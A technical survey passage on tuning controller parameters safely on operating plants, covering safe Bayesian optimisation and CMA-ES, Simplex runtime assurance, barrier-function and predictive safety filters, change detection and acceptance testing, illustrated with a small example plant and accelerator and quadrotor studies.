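Ordinary CMA-ES is a poor choice when each trial has to be safe. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compared it with a safe form of Bayesian optimisation on two simulated control tasks. In a swing-up task, about 11% of the settings CMA-ES tried were infeasible, compared with none for the safe method. In a car-following task, about 33% were infeasible for CMA-ES and about 10% for the safe method.

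Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, modify the sampling to avoid unsafe settings. Each generation of their safe CMA-ES works as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the safety results from the last five generations and find its steepest slope near the current mean. This is the estimated slope bound, L.
2. Around each safe setting already tried, mark out a region of radius (limit − measured safety value)/L. Together these regions form the predicted safe set.
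3. Draw new settings from the usual normal distribution and move any that fall outside the safe set to its nearest point.
4. Run the trials and update the distribution as in ordinary CMA-ES.

The algorithm measures distances relative to the current spread of its samples, so the regions stretch along directions in which CMA-ES has learned to take longer steps. It increases L when it has little data and after any unsafe trial. For instance, if half the trials in a generation are unsafe, it multiplies L by about 3.2.

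Estimating the slope near the mean can miss a steeper region farther away. Suppose the search on the small plant has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Within three standard deviations of the mean, the steepest slope is 7.8, about half the true maximum in the safe region. With this bound, a trial at k = 0.4 would certify gains down to 0.27, where the cost is 3.2. A new sample would have to fall more than four standard deviations from the mean to reach a gain that low, so much of the protection here comes from the narrow spread.

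Uchida and colleagues tested the method on four artificial functions with 5 and 20 parameters, running each test 50 times. With 5 parameters and 1,000 trials, more than 75% of runs had no unsafe trials. With 20 parameters, two functions had some unsafe early trials, probably because the model had too little data. In a second set of tests, with up to 200,000 trials per run, the median number of unsafe trials was zero for every function. But on one 20-parameter function, the safe version took almost twice as many trials as the comparison methods.

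These tests had no measurement noise, and each search started with ten settings already known to be safe. Both conditions are hard to meet on an operating plant. The method also applies only to continuous parameters, though *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) proposes a related approach for on/off choices.

### Local search that can recover from a crash

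*Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for plants that can tolerate a failed trial if a cut-out stops it in time. The method uses a Gaussian process to estimate the slope of the cost function at the current setting. For n parameters, it runs n + 1 nearby trials, chosen to make that estimate as accurate as possible, then takes a step of limited length and tests the new setting. If that test crashes, the search returns to the best setting that worked.

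A crashed trial has no usable cost, so the algorithm assigns it a virtual one. It takes the model's prediction for the crashed setting or for the current setting, whichever is higher, and adds three standard deviations. In the small-plant model used earlier, a crash at k = 2.2 after one trial of the incumbent would count as a cost of about 5. This steers the search away from the crashed setting without distorting the model the way a recorded cost in the thousands would.

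The researchers tuned a laboratory system of three connected water tanks, where a trial crashed if the water rose above a set level.

| Parameters tuned | Water limit | Trials | Time | Crashes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 litres | 33 | 1.5 hours | 0 | about 33% |
| 2 | 6.1 litres | not stated | not stated | 3 | similar |
| 5 | not stated | 54 | 2.7 hours | 0 | about 50% |

Two of the three crashes in the second experiment happened while the algorithm was measuring the slope, and the third happened after an update. Each time, an emergency stop prevented the water from rising further. The method doesn't guarantee that crashes won't happen, and three could be unacceptable on a plant without such a stop. It also assumes that a setting that worked once will work again, which isn't certain if the disturbances are large.

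Most of the improvement in the first experiment came from the first three updates. In simulation, though, random search solved the two-parameter problems in fewer trials, because the local search first had to leave a deliberately poor starting region. With more parameters, the local search found much better controllers than random search did with the same number of trials.

### Small continuous perturbations

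Extremum seeking estimates the slope of the cost without separate trials. It adds a slow sine wave of amplitude a to the setting and multiplies the measured cost by the same wave scaled to unit amplitude. If the plant settles much faster than the wave oscillates, the average of this product is about a/2 times the slope. The algorithm continuously moves the setting in the direction opposite to the estimated slope to reduce the cost.

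On the small plant with a = 0.05, the average product at the incumbent is only −0.071. Reducing its standard error to a third of that size takes about 10,000 steps, the length of 100 ordinary trials. A larger wave would take fewer steps but disturb the plant more.

Safe extremum seeking measures the slope of a safety quantity in the same way. When the setting approaches the limit, the algorithm changes the update to stop the setting from drifting further outwards. The usual guarantee is that slow and small enough perturbations can make any violation as small as desired, but it does not rule out violations. The average setting also needs some margin from the limit to leave room for the wave. If the average gain is about k = 0.285, where the small plant's cost is 3, a wave of amplitude 0.05 takes the gain down to 0.235, where the cost is 4.0.

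### Updating the gains during flight

M-GAPS updates the parameters at every control step and uses a model to calculate the slope. It keeps a running estimate y of how the plant's current state would differ if the parameters had been slightly different all along. On the small plant, the calculation at each step is

y(t+1) = (1.1 − k) y(t) − x(t)

G = 2(1 + 0.1k²) x y + 0.2k x²

and the new gain is k − γG, where γ is the learning rate. The formula for G is the same as in iterative feedback tuning, except that y comes from a model and not from a second trial. With γ = 0.001, the gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 500 steps if we ignore noise.

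*Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* uses this method in figure-8 flights with a small quadrotor, whose ten gains started at half the expert's values. The expert's tuning had taken several days. M-GAPS came close to the expert's performance after two or three laps, or 8 to 12 seconds.

The researchers also tested DiffTune, which uses the same kind of model but holds the gains fixed for an episode before each update. With the best episode length, it performed almost as well as M-GAPS, but its larger parameter changes made the quadrotor visibly jitter. It improved much more slowly with a poor episode length. A third method, which used no model, improved more slowly than both M-GAPS and DiffTune with its best episode length.

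M-GAPS requires the derivatives of the plant model, the controller and the cost, but the model doesn't have to be exact. When the researchers added a weight that increased the quadrotor's mass by about 60%, M-GAPS tracked the path substantially better than the expert's gains, even though its model still used the original mass. It also outperformed the expert's gains in strong, changing wind.

Other model errors can be dangerous. Suppose the small plant has the hidden one-step delay from earlier, so it becomes unstable at k = 1.0. The incumbent gain is close to the minimum of the cost, and the true slope at that gain is about −0.4. A model without the delay would give an average slope of −4.6 from the same recordings. M-GAPS would keep raising the gain until the plant became unstable, since the basic method has no safety limit. Smaller steps would only postpone the instability.

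Its theoretical guarantee assumes that, for any fixed parameters, the effect of the starting state fades quickly. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify and doesn't rule out poor local minima. The method may also be unsuitable for systems whose behaviour changes abruptly, such as walking robots making contact with the ground.

### When small steps get stuck

Local methods follow the slope of the cost, so a rise in cost can stop them even when it is safe. If the resonance in the earlier example raised the small plant's cost only to 1.5 for gains between 0.7 and 0.8, a local search from the incumbent would still stop near 0.7. SafeOpt, with a cost limit of 3, could test gains in that range and continue to the best gain beyond it.

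This may not happen often in controller tuning. Von Rohr and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that tuning problems often have only one minimum. Small steps can also be better when a setting takes a long time to change between trials. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a process temperature.

One compromise, TuRBO, runs Bayesian optimisation inside a small region around the best setting found so far. The region grows when the search finds improvements and shrinks when it doesn't. The search can therefore get past a stretch of worse settings if that stretch fits inside the region, but a larger region also increases the risk of trying a harmful setting.

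An engineer can check for local minima by starting the same search from several settings in a simulator. If the searches end at clearly different objective values, the result depends on the starting point. The engineer could then show that the best simulated setting is safe on the plant and start the real search there.

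## Guarding each trial and detecting a changed plant

Safe search and small steps make harmful settings less likely, but they act only between trials. During a trial, protection has to work at every control step. That protection can also become outdated when wear, load or weather changes the plant, so engineers need a way to detect such changes.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

The Simplex architecture lets an unproven controller run the plant while a trusted fallback stands by. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes it as a way to upgrade a controller while the system is running, and demonstrates it on a plasma process for making semiconductors. A monitor checks the plant at every step, and a switch hands control to the fallback when the monitor detects danger. In tuning, the incumbent controller is the natural fallback.

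The controller being supervised can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out during a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

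The monitor must act well before the plant reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines recoverable states as those from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on.

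For the small plant, let the deviation x stay within ±30 and the command u within ±5, and assume that the noise w never exceeds 3, which is three standard deviations. At a positive deviation x, the strongest correction and the worst noise lead to

1.1x − 5 + 3 = 1.1x − 2

This is no larger than x only if x is at most 20, so the recoverable states lie between −20 and 20. A deviation of 25 is within the limit, but the worst noise would push it past 30 in eight steps whatever the controller did. Without noise, the plant could recover from any deviation below 50. The plant may therefore recover from a deviation between 20 and 30, but no controller can guarantee that it will.

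The incumbent gain, k = 0.5, can recover from any deviation up to 20, because its command reaches the actuator's limit at a deviation of 10. A gain of 0.2 is also stable but would make a poor fallback, because persistent worst-case noise would push the deviation from zero to 25, where the actuator reaches its limit, and the deviation would then keep growing.

### How early to switch

A monitor that measures only the deviation has to allow for the worst command the tested setting could give. On the small plant, that command and the worst noise can take the deviation from x to 1.1x + 8, which stays within 20 only if x is at most 10.9, so the monitor must switch at that value.

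If the switch takes effect one step later, the threshold drops to 2.6. The incumbent exceeds that on about 3% of steps, so the guard would keep interrupting good trials. The guard's speed should therefore be judged by the longest time a decision can take, not the average. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a path-following robot. The average was 0.028 milliseconds and the worst case was 4.13 milliseconds, about 150 times as long but still under 10% of the control period.

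The monitor can switch later if it checks the proposed command as well as the state. It predicts the next state under that command and switches only if the prediction falls outside the recoverable range. At x = 16, for example, the incumbent's command would pass this check. Jäger and colleagues point out that an overly cautious estimate of the recoverable range also causes early switching. They reduce this by calculating the range for the current operating conditions and choosing between several fallback controllers.

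The engineer must also decide when to hand control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional design never hands it back. Their version returns control after recovery and retrains the neural controller that caused the problem. Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching back as soon as the danger passes can make the commands jump back and forth, which wears out actuators. For tuning, the simplest choice is to leave the fallback in control until the trial ends, because the interrupted trial no longer measures the tested setting cleanly anyway.

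### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the whole command. A safety filter changes it only as much as necessary. One common type uses a control barrier function b(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Schoellig and colleagues give the condition for a plant controlled in steps:

b(x(t+1)) − b(x(t)) ≥ −α(b(x(t)))

The function α sets how much of the remaining margin the plant may use up in one step. If α(b) = a·b, with a between 0 and 1, the margin can shrink by at most a fraction a. The filter applies the command that meets this condition and is closest to the proposed one.

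For the small plant, b(x) = 20 − |x| works. With a = 1 and noise of up to 3, the condition becomes

|1.1x + u| ≤ 17

The next table shows what the filter does with the commands from three settings. The proposed commands are already limited to the actuator's range of ±5.

| Deviation x | Highest safe command | k = −0.5 | k = 0 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5, unchanged | 0, unchanged | −5, unchanged |
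| 12 | 3.8 | 5 becomes 3.8 | 0, unchanged | −5, unchanged |
| 16 | −0.6 | 5 becomes −0.6 | 0 becomes −0.6 | −5, unchanged |
| 20 | −5 | 5 becomes −5 | 0 becomes −5 | −5, unchanged |
| 21 | −6.1, beyond the actuator | no safe command | no safe command | no safe command |

Reducing a makes the filter act earlier. With a = 0.5, the highest safe command at x = 16 is −2.6, and the filter starts to restrict the strongest outward command at a deviation of 3.3 instead of 10.9.

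The engineer needs a model that predicts the next state, a bound on that model's error and a valid function b. Schoellig and colleagues note that b is generally hard to construct for nonlinear plants and usually covers only part of the true safe set. Reachability analysis can compute almost the whole set on a grid of states, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

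Jäger and colleagues add that limits on the command or conflicting constraints can leave the filter without a solution. They also warn of rapid switching near the boundary, whereas Hobbs and colleagues recommend these filters because their commands vary smoothly. Both can be right because the filtered command changes continuously with the state, even though noise near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off.

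### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need the whole safe set in advance. At each step, it looks for a sequence of T commands that would bring the plant to a small region already known to be safe. In the notation of the small plant, it chooses u₀, …, u_{T−1} to minimise

(u₀ − u_proposed)²

subject to three conditions:

- Each predicted state follows from the one before according to the model.
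- Every predicted state and command stays within its limits.
- The last state lies in the terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

The filter applies only the first command and repeats the calculation at the next step. If the system can still be kept safe after the proposed command, the filter passes that command unchanged.

On the small plant, the terminal set can be −10 to 10. From a deviation of 10, the incumbent takes the plant to 0.6 × 10 + 3 = 9 under the worst noise, which is inside the set. From further out, the plan applies the strongest correction until the plant reaches the set. Under the worst noise, five steps are enough to recover from a deviation of 13.8, ten from 16.1 and twenty from 18.5. A longer plan therefore certifies more states, but it can't extend the range beyond 20.

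Hobbs and colleagues point out that longer predictions are also more sensitive to model errors. Schoellig and colleagues describe versions that tighten the limits to allow for such errors. They also note that the calculation is a standard quadratic problem for a linear plant with simple limits, but much harder for a nonlinear one.

A simpler variant simulates a fixed fallback controller instead of searching for a plan. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that with such checks, the fallback need not be verified in advance. If the fallback can't produce a new safe plan, the plant can follow the last plan that passed the check. In their case study, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands but still kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding.

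### What a guard does not prevent

A filter can keep the plant within its limits even when control is very poor. With k = 0 on the small plant, the deviation grows until the filter starts to act, then stays around 17. The cost is then about 290 per step, compared with 1.60 for the incumbent.

At a gain of 2.5, the actuator's limit turns the instability into a limit cycle, as it did earlier at k = 5.2. If the deviation starts within ±5.8 and the noise stays below 3, the deviation remains in that range, so the filter never acts. Even without noise, the oscillation produces a cost of about 8 per step. Preventing poor service therefore requires a separate limit on cost.

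The protection also depends on its assumptions. Normally distributed noise exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 steps, so it will sometimes exceed the assumed bound of 3. A single large disturbance near the boundary can push the plant out of the recoverable range, although the fallback will usually bring it back. Errors in the model are more serious because they persist. If the small plant's growth factor is 1.2 instead of 1.1, the recoverable range is only ±10, and a filter built for ±20 will allow states from which it can't guarantee recovery.

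Some plants also have no obvious safe state. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop the way a car can, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest having it circle in a safe area. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the fallback controller and the decision module both work correctly. A broken sensor or a stalled computer can make the monitor and the fallback fail at the same time, so both should share as few parts as possible with the controller under test.

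### Rules for stopping a trial

An abort rule ends the trial when a measurement crosses a threshold. It needs no model to run, but choosing a good threshold takes some knowledge of how fast the plant can move. On the small plant, a threshold of 5 would stop about 0.6% of the incumbent's 100-step trials. But it would stop many trials at k = 0.2, which is slow but stable, because the deviation there exceeds 5 on about three steps per trial. A threshold of 10 would almost never stop the incumbent. At k = 0 the deviation typically takes about 16 steps to reach 10, and the incumbent can still bring the plant back from there.

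Too many false alarms can make operators disable the protection. When engineers were developing the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The engineers therefore measured when pilots felt a recovery had to begin. They concluded that a manoeuvre would not count as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

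Mishra and colleagues back up their stability formula and short simulation with a rule for ending a trial early. The formula covers the proportional gain K_p and the integral gain K_i. In one version, K_i must be positive and less than

(1 + K·K_p) / (K·Δt)

where K is the strength of the plant's response and Δt the time between control steps. A further condition rules out very large proportional gains. The simulation then rejects settings with too much overshoot or an actuator that stays at its limit throughout. Finally, a divergence detector stops runaway trials so that their extreme costs don't distort the search's model.

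The formula excludes only extreme settings. With K = 1, Δt = 0.01 seconds and the final proportional gain of 10, it allows integral gains up to 1,100, while the tuned value was 25. It also omits delays and the derivative gain, so the other two checks matter more. Ending a trial is harmless in simulation, but on a real plant something else has to take over control.

### Recording interrupted trials

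An intervention can make a dangerous setting look acceptable. Suppose the small plant starts at zero with k = 0, and an operator switches to the incumbent after ten steps. The first ten steps have an average cost of 8.2, but the incumbent then reduces the deviation and runs the plant normally. Over all 100 steps, the expected cost is 2.68, below the safety limit of 3 in the earlier examples. Without the switch, the expected cost in the linear model would be about 43 million. A search that attributed the 2.68 to k = 0 would add an unstable setting to its safe set.

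An algorithm that learns a model of the plant can get it wrong if the log contains only the proposed command, not the one the filter applied. For example, at x = 16, the setting k = −0.5 gives a proposed command of 5, but the filter applies −0.6. Without noise, the next deviation is 17. Using the proposed command, the algorithm would calculate a growth factor of (17 − 5)/16 = 0.75, and the plant would appear stable without control. Using the applied command gives the correct value, (17 + 0.6)/16 = 1.1.

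A policy trained behind a filter can also come to depend on it. If the algorithm receives only the filtered results, training does not discourage dangerous commands that the filter always corrects. The good results then come from the policy and the filter together, so removing the filter later would leave an untested controller.

The log should give the time and reason for every intervention, as for an aborted trial. It should also contain:

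- the proposed and the applied command at every step
- the state of the plant at the first intervention
- the cost up to that point, separately from the cost of the whole trial
- the number of steps on which the guard acted and the size of its changes

The cumulative cost of tuning should include the cost of the whole trial, because the people who depend on the plant experienced all of it. But the search should treat the setting as a violation or give it a deliberately high virtual cost, as von Rohr and colleagues do for crashes. If the guard acts often near one group of settings, the engineer should also check whether the guard's limits are too tight before rejecting those settings.

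### When a safe setting becomes unsafe

All these protections can fail if the plant changes. If wear raises the small plant's growth factor from 1.1 to 1.2, the range of stable gains shifts from 0.1–2.1 to 0.2–2.2. At k = 0.3, the cost rises from 2.80 to 5.31, which is now above the limit of 3. The fallback may need to change too. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the plant so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

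The cost at the current setting may not reveal the change. At k = 1.01, the best gain before the change, the cost rises only from 1.11 to 1.14, far less than the noise in one trial. Weeks of trials at that gain would give no warning that the edge of the safe range had moved.

Monitoring the plant's behaviour directly works better here. If the engineer knows the effect of a command, they can estimate the growth factor to within about 0.03 from 1,000 steps of ordinary records at k = 1.01. A change of 0.1 in the growth factor would then be clear, even though the cost would have hardly changed.

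### Detecting a change and starting again

Holzapfel and colleagues designed event-triggered SafeOpt, or ETSO, for plants that change suddenly but not often. It works as follows:

1. Start from the fallback setting and run SafeOpt for a fixed number of trials. Then use the safe setting with the best predicted performance.
2. After every trial, including those after the search has ended, compare the measured performance with the model's prediction.
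3. If the difference is too large, discard all earlier data except the latest trial and run the fallback. Set a new safety limit from its result and restart the search.

The theoretical trigger is

|measured cost − μ(θ)| > c · (σ(θ) + σ_n)

where μ and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation, σ_n is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and c grows slowly with the number of trials since the last restart. Holzapfel and colleagues found this threshold too high in practice and replaced the bracket with ¾σ(θ) + ¼σ_n.

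In the small plant, a lower threshold detects more changes but causes more false restarts. After ten trials of the incumbent, σ is about 0.10 and σ_n is 0.33, and c is about 4 with typical constants. The change in growth factor raises the incumbent's cost from 1.60 to 2.01. The theoretical threshold of about 1.7 would detect this change in fewer than 1% of trials, while the lower threshold of about 0.65 would detect it in roughly one trial in three. But the lower threshold would restart the search after about 6% of trials in which nothing had changed, and each false restart discards useful data.

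The researchers tuned four gains on a small quadcopter, then weakened its inner attitude controller. They compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt, one that stopped searching after a fixed number of trials and one that continued.

| Test | ETSO | SafeOpt, search stopped | SafeOpt, search continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, attitude gains cut to 65% | no crashes | no crashes | 50 crashes in 50 runs |
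| Hardware, attitude gains cut to 40% | no crashes | 2 crashes in 10 runs | 2 crashes in 10 runs |

The simulation shows clearly that continuing to explore with outdated data can be disastrous. The hardware evidence is weaker, because the difference between two crashes and none in ten runs could easily be due to chance.

The trigger also must not fire on harmless changes. When the researchers switched the flight path from a flat figure-8 to a flat hourglass, performance hardly changed and ETSO didn't restart. When they added changes in altitude, ETSO restarted in simulation and then performed better than both versions of SafeOpt.

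The safety proof assumes that the fallback is safe before and after every change, that the trigger detects every change that matters, and that the setting in use when a change happens doesn't cause a failure before the trial ends. ETSO reacts only after a trial, so it can't ensure the last condition. Where that condition might not hold, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest adding crash prevention like GoSafe's, which can interrupt a trial.

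### Forgetting old trials gradually

A sudden restart is less suitable when the plant wears slowly. The model's predictions shift with each new measurement, so no single trial may differ enough from them to trigger a restart. Time-varying Bayesian optimisation instead gives older trials less weight. Holzapfel and colleagues describe two families of methods, one that models the change as a random process and one that assumes a limit on the total change. They note that existing methods focus on performance and don't address safe exploration.

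Forgetting makes the safe set shrink unless the search keeps repeating trials. In the earlier model of the small plant, with β = 2, a limit of 3 and one trial of the incumbent, suppose each later trial reduces the correlation with that result by 5%. The incumbent's pessimistic bound then rises above 3 after five later trials, assuming that no nearby setting has run in the meantime, and the search has to rerun the incumbent or stop. This caution is reasonable if the plant drifts that fast, but otherwise the search uses many trials to confirm results that were still valid.

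*Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't require choosing a forgetting rate. The method keeps a set of possible plant models, selects one that agrees with the data and uses a robust controller designed for it. When new data rule out that model, the method selects another. If the true plant is in the set, the method guarantees an upper limit on the total number of violations and on the largest deviation, but it doesn't guarantee zero violations.

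In 900 simulated tests of swinging up a pole on a cart, it performed only slightly worse than a controller that knew the true plant. Such a method learns little when the plant's deviations are small. If the small plant's noise can reach 3, a single step determines the growth factor to within 0.3 from a deviation of 10, but only to within 3 from a deviation of 1.

### A fixed policy with an adaptive inner loop

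Reinforcement learning could in principle keep updating its policy as the plant changes. But Vernade and colleagues point out in their August 2026 tutorial that the usual algorithms seek the best final policy, and their objective doesn't account for performance during learning. Safety requirements have to be included in the cost, and the algorithm may still violate them while it learns. The tutorial adds that choosing mostly actions that already look good tends to reduce costs early, but the objective doesn't guarantee good performance during learning.

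As one alternative, they leave the learned policy fixed and adapt only a simple controller beneath it. They demonstrate this on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The soft actor-critic algorithm learned to make it run after about 200,000 steps. When they later halved the damping in every joint, as lubrication might, performance dropped sharply because the policy's motor torques no longer suited the joints.

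The desired running motion was still right, so the researchers trained a policy that chose joint angles instead of torques. A low-level controller turned these angles into motor commands. With fixed gains, this approach worked only slightly better than choosing torques after the change. When the low-level controller adapted its gains to restore the original joint behaviour, the robot ran well again, and the policy did not have to be retrained.

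The demonstration favoured the method, because the researchers knew that only the damping would change and adapted only the gain that compensates for it. They also needed another 200,000 steps of normal operation to learn how the joints should behave, a very small learning rate to prevent instability, and a fixed range for the adapted gain. They replaced the usual tracking error with a one-step prediction error, because the robot's contact with the ground made the tracking error uninformative. That change removed the adaptive controller's theoretical guarantees, so a real plant using this arrangement would still need a guard on every trial.

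## Deciding whether to tune in service and accepting the result

Even a search with good safeguards can make a plant perform worse for a while, so an engineer must first judge whether the improvement will be worth it. After the search, the engineer must decide whether the new setting is good enough to replace the old one. On some plants, laws and safety standards also govern how the setting may be replaced.

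### Five questions before the first trial

It helps to ask these questions in order:

1. How much better than the incumbent could the plant perform?
2. How many trials can it afford?
3. How bad could the worst credible trial be?
4. What would stop that trial or limit the harm?
5. How would the plant get back to the incumbent?

The first step is to estimate the expected saving, because it limits the benefit of any search. An engineer can do this from old logs or from a simulator that reproduces the incumbent controller's records. On the small plant, the best controller gain saves 0.49 per trial, about 31% of the incumbent's cost. If the search has only a 60% chance of finding that saving and otherwise leaves the incumbent in place, the expected saving is 0.29 per trial.

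The number of trials worth running depends on the resources each one uses and on how long the plant will stay the same, since the next change may erase the improvement from tuning.

The worst credible trial is the worst setting in the search range under the worst conditions the engineer can't rule out. Suppose the range for the small plant ends at k = 0.9. The expected cost there is 1.13, but with the hidden one-step delay from earlier it would be 8.6. The engineer should plan for 8.6 unless they have ruled out the delay.

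Protection then has to cover that trial, including the model error that makes it so bad. A safety filter whose model omits the delay might not protect against it. Safety also depends on the controller's structure. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, whereas Bayesian tuning inherits the properties of the controller it tunes.

Restoring a controller's old settings does not always restore its performance. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) reports that settings that had worked well at SuperKEKB, a particle collider in Japan, often performed worse when operators reused them, because the machine had changed. The engineer should therefore rehearse the return to the incumbent before the first trial and check its performance afterwards.

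If the worst credible trial could injure someone and nothing independent of the tuner would stop it in time, the engineer should tune offline or keep the current controller settings, however large the expected benefit of tuning in service.

### The break-even calculation

For ordinary losses such as wasted energy or delay, the engineer can calculate how long a search takes to pay for itself:

trials to repay = N × (mean cost during search − incumbent cost) / (incumbent cost − new cost)

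where N is the number of trials in the search. Suppose a search on the small plant takes 60 trials at a mean cost of 3.0. The incumbent costs 1.60, so the search costs an extra 60 × 1.40 = 84. If it finds the best gain, the plant then saves 0.49 per trial and repays the 84 after about 171 trials.

| Search | Extra cost | Saving per trial afterwards | Trials to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 trials at a mean cost of 3.0, ending at the best gain | 84 | 0.49 | 171 |
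| The same search, ending at k = 0.7 | 84 | 0.35 | 240 |
| 60 trials at a mean cost of 1.8, ending at the best gain | 12 | 0.49 | 24 |
| The four-trial SafeOpt expansion, ending at k = 0.94 | −1.5 | 0.48 | none |

In this example, milder trials shorten the repayment time far more than a slightly better final setting does.

Suppose that the plant changes 100 trials after the first search in the table ends. By then it has recovered 49 of the 84, leaving 35. If the change introduces the one-step delay, the tuned gain of 1.01 becomes unstable and the plant has to return to the incumbent. The search then has a net loss of 35, not counting any harm from the instability. If wear instead raises the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.2, the tuned gain's advantage over the incumbent grows to 0.87 per trial, and the plant recovers the remaining 35 in about 40 trials.

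An engineer who expects a change that wipes out the gain can work backwards from its date. If the plant will run H more trials before then, the search breaks even only if

1.40 N ≤ 0.49 (H − N)

so N can be at most about 26% of H. With 160 trials until the change, the search can use 41 of them at this mean cost.

At SuperKEKB the best settings shift unpredictably within a few hours, and one search takes 27 to 40 minutes. If a search takes 40 minutes and the new setting stays good until three hours after the search began, operators benefit from it for 140 minutes. The search has a net benefit only if the average loss during it is less than 3.5 times the average gain afterwards.

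The calculation leaves out engineers' time, which is easy to add. It also leaves out the risk of serious harm, which doesn't belong in the sum because a saving of 0.49 per trial doesn't compensate for an injury.

### Comparing the candidate with the incumbent

The setting that a search recommends is only a candidate. The engineer should stop all adaptation, hold the candidate's parameters fixed and run new trials of both the candidate and the incumbent.

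Comparing the candidate with old records of the incumbent can mislead, because conditions may have changed since then. If the variance of the small plant's disturbances fell by 20% after the search, the incumbent's cost would drop from 1.60 to 1.28. An engineer who compared the candidate with last month's records would credit the tuning with a 0.32 improvement that came from calmer conditions. Switching between the two settings in random order avoids this, as long as the plant settles before each measurement.

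Ten trials of each setting are enough to confirm a large improvement. The standard deviation of a 100-step trial is 0.33 at the incumbent and 0.16 at the best gain, so the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of 0.12. The true difference of 0.49 is about four times that. With the same noise, about 54 trials of each setting would be needed for a difference of 0.1 to equal two standard errors.

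The chosen candidate's score from the search is biased upward, because a setting is more likely to be chosen if noise raised its score. To allow for noise, Kato and Mitsuka measured how much injection efficiency, the share of the delivered beam current that a storage ring captures, varied over half an hour without tuning. They counted an improvement only if it exceeded three times a cautious estimate of the standard deviation, which came to 7.9% on one ring and 10.0% on the other. Among 40 equally good settings, the luckiest result would typically be 2.2 standard deviations above average. Using their cautious estimates, that is about 5.6% and 7.1%, somewhat below the thresholds.

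A controller with a good average cost can also behave badly. On the small plant, k = 1.57 has the same expected cost, 1.60, as the incumbent. But with k = 1.57 the deviation tends to change sign at every step, and the mean-square command is eight times as large. A plot of the deviation and the command shows this at once. Stenger and colleagues recommend reporting such trajectories alongside the cost. The engineer should also look at the worst trial, the violations and the actuator's activity, as during the search.

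The comparison should cover conditions that the search may have missed, such as start-up, heavy load and a sudden change of target. For example, thirty trials on one quiet night would not show how the setting performs under heavy load.

### What a run without violations proves

Suppose a setting breaks its safety limit in a fraction p of trials. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

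p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no violations in 30 trials, the bound is 9.5%, so the engineer can't rule out that almost one trial in ten will break the limit. A single violation would raise the bound to about 15%.

| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Time if a trial lasts one day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 month |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 3 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 10 months |
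| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 8 years |

Counting violations therefore cannot show that a serious accident is very rare. Recording how close each trial came to the limit gives more information. With k = 1.01 and normal noise, the small plant's largest deviation over 30 trials will usually stay below 4, far from a limit of 30. But this is reassuring only if the trials included the kind of disturbance that might cause an accident.

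Adding the trials from the search to the count is invalid, for two reasons. If a 60-trial search had no violations, combining it with 30 more clean trials would make 90 and wrongly lower the bound to 3.3%.

First, the formula assumes that every trial has the same violation rate, but the search tried many settings. A safe trial at k = 0.6 doesn't show how often k = 1.0 breaks the limit.

Second, even the search's trials of the final setting are a biased sample, because the search would probably have rejected that setting after a violation. Suppose 20 settings each have a 10% chance of a violation per trial, and the search tries each one ten times. Each setting has a 35% chance of finishing without a violation, so about seven will. The search picks one of these seven, and its ten clean trials make it look safer than the settings that had violations, although it isn't.

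The engineer should also fix the number of acceptance trials in advance. A setting with a violation rate of 10% has a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without a violation, but an engineer who restarts the count after each violation will eventually get 30 in a row.

### Live tuning at particle accelerators

Stenger and colleagues classify only 11 of their 110 hardware studies as industrial or process control. Some of the best-documented recent work comes from particle accelerators, where a bad setting can damage equipment.

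At SuperKEKB, no simulation reproduced the real injection system accurately, so Kato and Mitsuka tuned it entirely on the machine. They limited the search to three parameters that were important and carried a relatively low risk of damage. Each search took 40 trials within a small region around the current setting, and they relied on experienced operators' knowledge to set the region's size. The tool moved the magnets in small steps because a sudden change could trigger a beam abort. In tests in November and December 2024, the largest increase in injection efficiency was 32%.

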